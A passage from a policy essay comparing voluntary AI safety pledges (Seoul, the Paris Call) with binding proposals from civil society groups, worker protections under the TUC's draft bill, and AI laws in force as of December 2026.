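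It is harder to know how much of this the pledge caused. Anthropic published its framework eight months before the Seoul summit, and METR had proposed the idea earlier in 2023. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. I think the pledge probably led some companies to publish frameworks they would otherwise have published later or not at all, and that the law explains much of the recent improvement.

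Public promises also gave critics a standard to judge companies by. The 60 parliamentarians could accuse Google of a specific breach because it had signed a specific text, and the Midas Project could report that companies had missed a deadline because one had been set. This pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation in countries with a free press and active watchdogs, and it has had no visible effect on some others.

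The pledges had a more lasting effect through legislation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) shows that laws in California and New York now require large developers to publish and follow frameworks much like those promised at Seoul, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for them. Lawmakers could draw on documents that companies had already written, which made it harder for the industry to call the requirement unworkable.

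In those places, voluntary frameworks came before binding rules and did not prevent them, which counts against the strongest form of the AI Now Institute's warning. The warning better fits Britain, where the government answered a question about mandatory commitments by pointing to the Seoul agreements.

### The Paris Call

Governments and companies have nevertheless kept making voluntary pledges. On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting of political leaders and AI executives, many attending by video, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The meeting was separate from the series of AI summits, but the official text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork. It also refers to the "urgency" of getting results in areas such as incident reporting and verification.

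Published lists of the signatories differ. The Dutch government's copy of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine countries, including France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. It leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. Google and Meta had signed at Seoul, but nothing obliged them to sign again.

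Signatory developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This promise is more concrete than most of the Seoul text. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the parties commit to sharing information about serious incidents, but they commit only to exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", not to creating one.

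The promise on independent testing is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allows outside testing can continue as before, and one that allows none could argue that this is its existing practice.

The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks any means of enforcement. Stanciuc also points out that it sets no shared risk limits, so each developer can still decide for itself how much danger is too much, as at Seoul. None of the promises has a deadline.

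In one new passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. At Seoul, the companies had promised to follow their own standards. But the new commitment applies only where an authority has adopted a standard, and if that standard is legally binding, the company must obey it whether or not it signed in Paris.

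## What the groups want instead

On the first day of the Bletchley summit, a dozen of the civil society participants issued a joint communiqué. In the text published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, they ask governments to start by enforcing the laws that already apply to AI. They also want new laws that require independent testing at every stage of a system's development and use, establish liability and redress when a system harms someone, and let regulators impose sanctions.

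The signatories wanted the evaluators to be independent of industry and to have access to data on terms set by regulators and researchers. They wrote that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". Sunak used almost the same phrase the next day, but he mentioned only the marking. Who chooses the test also matters, because a company that picks its own can pass it honestly and still have a dangerous product.

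Seven organisations and five individual researchers signed. Several of the organisations work mainly on present harms such as discrimination, but the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank concerned with extreme risks. People in these two fields often see each other as rivals for attention, yet both could use a tester whom the company cannot turn away. The communiqué left open what should happen after a bad test result, and the groups' own proposals differ widely on this.

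### How the proposals differ

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which published its criticism of voluntary testing in May 2024, would give regulators the most power. It proposed that AISI and sector regulators be able to block releases, take unsafe products off the market, and compel companies to hand over models, training data and documentation. This goes further than the communiqué and amounts to pre-market approval, a legal requirement that a regulator allow a product before anyone can sell it, as with medicines.

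The Ada Lovelace Institute was concerned with more than frontier models, and one of its examples of a product to block was voice-cloning software, which fraudsters already use. Its 2023 briefing *Regulating AI in the UK*, which made 18 recommendations, also suggested trialling an AI ombudsman to help individuals with complaints, and funding unions and consumer groups to hold users of AI to account. It wanted clearer liability rules because large developers can pass legal risk to the smaller firms that build on their models or buy the resulting products.

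The TUC's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024) is a complete draft law that would regulate employers. The TUC produced it with the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy and specialist barristers at Cloisters Chambers, according to the centre's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024). The bill covers decisions about employees, workers and jobseekers that an AI system takes or supports, if they could affect someone's legal rights or have a similarly significant effect. It applies whether or not the software uses a frontier model. Soon after the bill appeared, the law firm Linklaters noted in *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?* that it had no government backing.

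The AI Now Institute wants governments to limit the power of the largest companies directly. In the communiqué, the institute and the other signatories had warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on AI risked "further concentrating power in the tech industry". Competition authorities could, for instance, block a takeover or stop a cloud provider from favouring its own models. Regulators would probably find it easier to control companies that could not outspend them. The effect on safety is less certain. More competitors could also mean more pressure to release a model early, which was Amba Kak's worry about the pledges.

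Amnesty International and Access Now want binding human rights duties. David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty argued after the Bletchley summit, in the PoliticsHome article *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, that only enforceable regulation would let the people worst affected seek justice and would force developers to act on what evaluators found. They wanted evaluators to measure a system's effects on human rights as well as its technical performance.

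Access Now wants some uses of AI banned regardless of test results. Its 2024 essay *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* gives biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing as examples. Its *Oral Statement* to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, supports binding legal standards for surveillance technology and AI. The statement also calls for a halt to the development and use of AI tools that facilitate violations of humanitarian and human rights law, especially in war.

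The 2024 essay also called some of the risks that worry groups like the Centre for Long-Term Resilience science fiction that would never materialise. Other campaigners have since come closer to sharing the centre's concerns. After the Geneva meeting, five civil society coalitions published a joint report, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which lists uses of AI that they want governments to ban or suspend. The list includes biometric mass surveillance and harmful social scoring, but also AI that meaningfully enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

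### An unsafe model and a dismissed worker

Suppose a company is a week away from releasing a new model. An outside tester finds that an ordinary user can get around the model's refusals in an afternoon and obtain a working plan for attacking a hospital's computers, but the company thinks the tester is exaggerating.

Under the Seoul commitments, a tester takes part only if the company invites it. If the company decides the remaining risk is below its own threshold, it can release the model and say it has kept its promise, though the tester can complain publicly if its contract allows.

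A disclosure-and-audit law would require the company to publish a safety framework, follow it, and let an independent auditor check once a year that it had done so. The company still releases the model next week. Some months later, the auditor reads the tester's warning and checks whether the company followed its own framework, and the authorities can fine the company if it did not. A company that expects this will probably be more careful. But the model will already have been available for months, and if the company set a lax threshold, the auditor may find nothing wrong.

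Under the Ada Lovelace Institute's system, the company cannot release the model until a regulator approves it. The regulator reads the tester's report, repeats the test with access to the training data, and refuses permission or demands stronger safeguards. The regulator may make mistakes, such as refusing a model no more dangerous than those already on sale, but the company has to persuade someone else that the model is safe before releasing it.

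Now suppose the company fixes the fault and the regulator approves the model. A software firm uses it to build a tool that scores warehouse staff. The tool counts one woman's hospital appointments as idle time, her score falls, and her employer dismisses her.

None of the three systems would help her much, since the fault is in the tool and in how her employer relied on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants sector regulators to test such products, but it pointed out in its 2024 statement on the government's plans that the British workplace has no dedicated AI regulator. An ombudsman could take up her complaint. Banning predictive policing or breaking up a large technology company would not affect her case. A human rights duty might help if the tool discriminated against disabled people and she could enforce the duty.

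Under the TUC's bill, her employer would have had to assess the tool's risks, share the assessment with staff and discuss their concerns at least a month before using it. After the decision, she could have asked for a written explanation and for a review by a trained person with the power to change the decision. The employer would normally have had 28 days to answer each request.

If that failed, she could go to an employment tribunal. Her dismissal would be automatically unfair if the main reason for it was unfair reliance on the AI system, and her employer would have to show that it decided fairly. She would not need the minimum length of service that unfair dismissal claims usually require. If she also claimed discrimination, the employer would have to disprove it. An employer that had bought the tool unmodified, audited it and put safeguards in place would have a defence, though others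 in the supply chain could still be liable.

Under the bill, an employer does not have to explain a decision if an explanation is "not reasonably practicable", and the same exception removes the right to human reconsideration. This weakness matters more as the software gets harder to understand, because an employer could say that nobody knows why the tool gave a worker a low score. If she were dismissed, she could still claim unfair dismissal, and an employer who could not explain the score would struggle to defend the claim. But only employees have that protection, so a courier or driver with a looser contract could be left without an explanation, reconsideration or a dismissal claim.

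The TUC's bill would also do nothing to protect the hospital. To prevent both harms, a government would need powers over developers like those the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes, and rights against employers like those in the TUC's bill.

### Objections to binding rules

Approval would be expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and thought regulating AI might cost more because of the skills and computing power it requires. In February 2024 the British government was offering regulators an extra £10 million. The institute suggested industry fees or levies, which drug and finance companies already pay. A flat fee would burden a start-up far more than Google, so the charge would have to rise with a company's size.

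Employers would bear costs too, though the TUC's draft lets ministers relax the duties for very small businesses. Some employers want a law anyway. Erin Young of the Institute of Directors, which represents about 20,000 directors and senior business leaders, said in Computing's *Business and policy leaders join peers in renewed call* that businesses fear uncertainty rather than regulation. She was thinking of boards that do not know who is liable when a system they have bought causes harm. This is a good argument for clear liability rules, but it does not show that businesses would welcome pre-market approval.

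The British government's main objection is that a national law has limited reach. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued that Britain could make access for testers a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people. A developer might comply, or it might decide that the British market did not justify the effort. Even a complete British ban on a dangerous model would not stop someone abroad from using it to attack a British hospital.

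Reynolds's objection is therefore serious for frontier models, but it has little force against the TUC's bill, because a warehouse in Leeds is subject to British employment law whether its software comes from California or Shenzhen.

Regulators may also lack the expertise to make good decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's own research found that current evaluations cannot establish whether a model is safe. If so, an approval body would sometimes block harmless models and approve dangerous ones. The institute replies that approval powers would improve the tests, because companies would have to produce evidence that satisfied the regulator. That is plausible over several years, but it would help less with the first decisions. A regulator could begin with the few dangers that specialists already know how to test for.

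The concern about delay is harder to dismiss. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation for the British delays, but Britain has no dedicated AI law, so other laws or commercial decisions must account for them. The EU has a much more demanding law, yet its figure is only four percentage points higher. Neither place requires approval before release, so we cannot infer from this research how long approval would take.

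Smith also points out that researchers had just used OpenAI tools to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. A country that waits for a new model may leave its own systems exposed to attackers who already have it. A regulator could reduce this risk by letting security teams use a model before the public, but it would need to act quickly.

The last worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The risk grows if the industry funds the regulator and employs most of the experts. Medicines companies help to develop the standards for their own products, although the regulator has the final say. Gaia Marcus, speaking at the same event as Young, cited a poll in which 84% of the British public feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when regulating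 AI. A captured regulator's approval could also reassure people without protecting them, a harm that the AI Now Institute attributes to voluntary pledges. Funding unions and consumer groups to challenge the regulator's decisions would help, as would publishing the reasons for those decisions. But capture is a weak argument for keeping the current system, because the Seoul commitments already leave the decision to the company itself.

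### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the communiqué. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers, evaluate their models itself and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers do not need the Commission's permission before a release, so the Act falls short of the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed system.

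The Act also treats software for hiring, monitoring and dismissing people as high-risk, and employers will have to tell staff before using it. But a 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Act goes further than the TUC's draft on emotion recognition. It bans such systems at work except for medical or safety reasons, while the TUC's draft would ban only high-risk decisions that use them to a worker's detriment. Access Now considers the Act far too weak, because it left some of the most dangerous uses legal and exempted police and migration authorities from transparency requirements.

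The American state laws resemble the disclosure-and-audit law in the example. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to have safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to the trade publication The Paypers. The Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so that fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. All three laws concern developers and severe risks, so they would give the dismissed warehouse worker no remedy.

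South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also covers systems that make important decisions about people, such as hiring decisions. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a small sum for a large company. Yeo-Kyeong Chang of the Institute for Digital Rights complains in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea Faces Discussion and Concerns Regarding an ‘AI-Based Society’* that the science ministry excluded civil society while drafting the law and that the law protects human rights poorly.

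Chang also gives an example of why campaigners want checks before a system is used. Korean groups persuaded the government to stop a project to identify "suspicious" behaviour at airport immigration. By then, the contractors had trained their systems on about 170 million immigration records, including people's faces and nationalities.

More governments now support compulsory testing, at least in principle. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), dated 21 September, lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The leaders and ministers called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. They also asked UN members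 to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

The leaders ask companies to include mandatory testing in their own safety protocols, but do not promise to pass laws requiring it. Their wording is looser than the call for binding safety measures described in The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The call contains nothing about redress or work. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign it, and neither did the UK.

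In July 2024 a new British government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) welcomed this and asked for a bill early in the parliament, followed by wider legislation in areas such as AI at work. Two years later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found the government still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The government wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate common safeguards before it introduces a dedicated law at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued for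 the opposite order in 2023, saying that international agreements were unlikely to work without strong domestic rules.

The government has nevertheless sought some powers over foreign developers. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that, by Smith's account, would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. The amendment could cover a developer if, for example, a British energy company relied on its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* adds that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would have to follow. The amendment is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass an AI law. Because it concerns only cyber security, it might protect the hospital in the example but would not help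 the warehouse worker.
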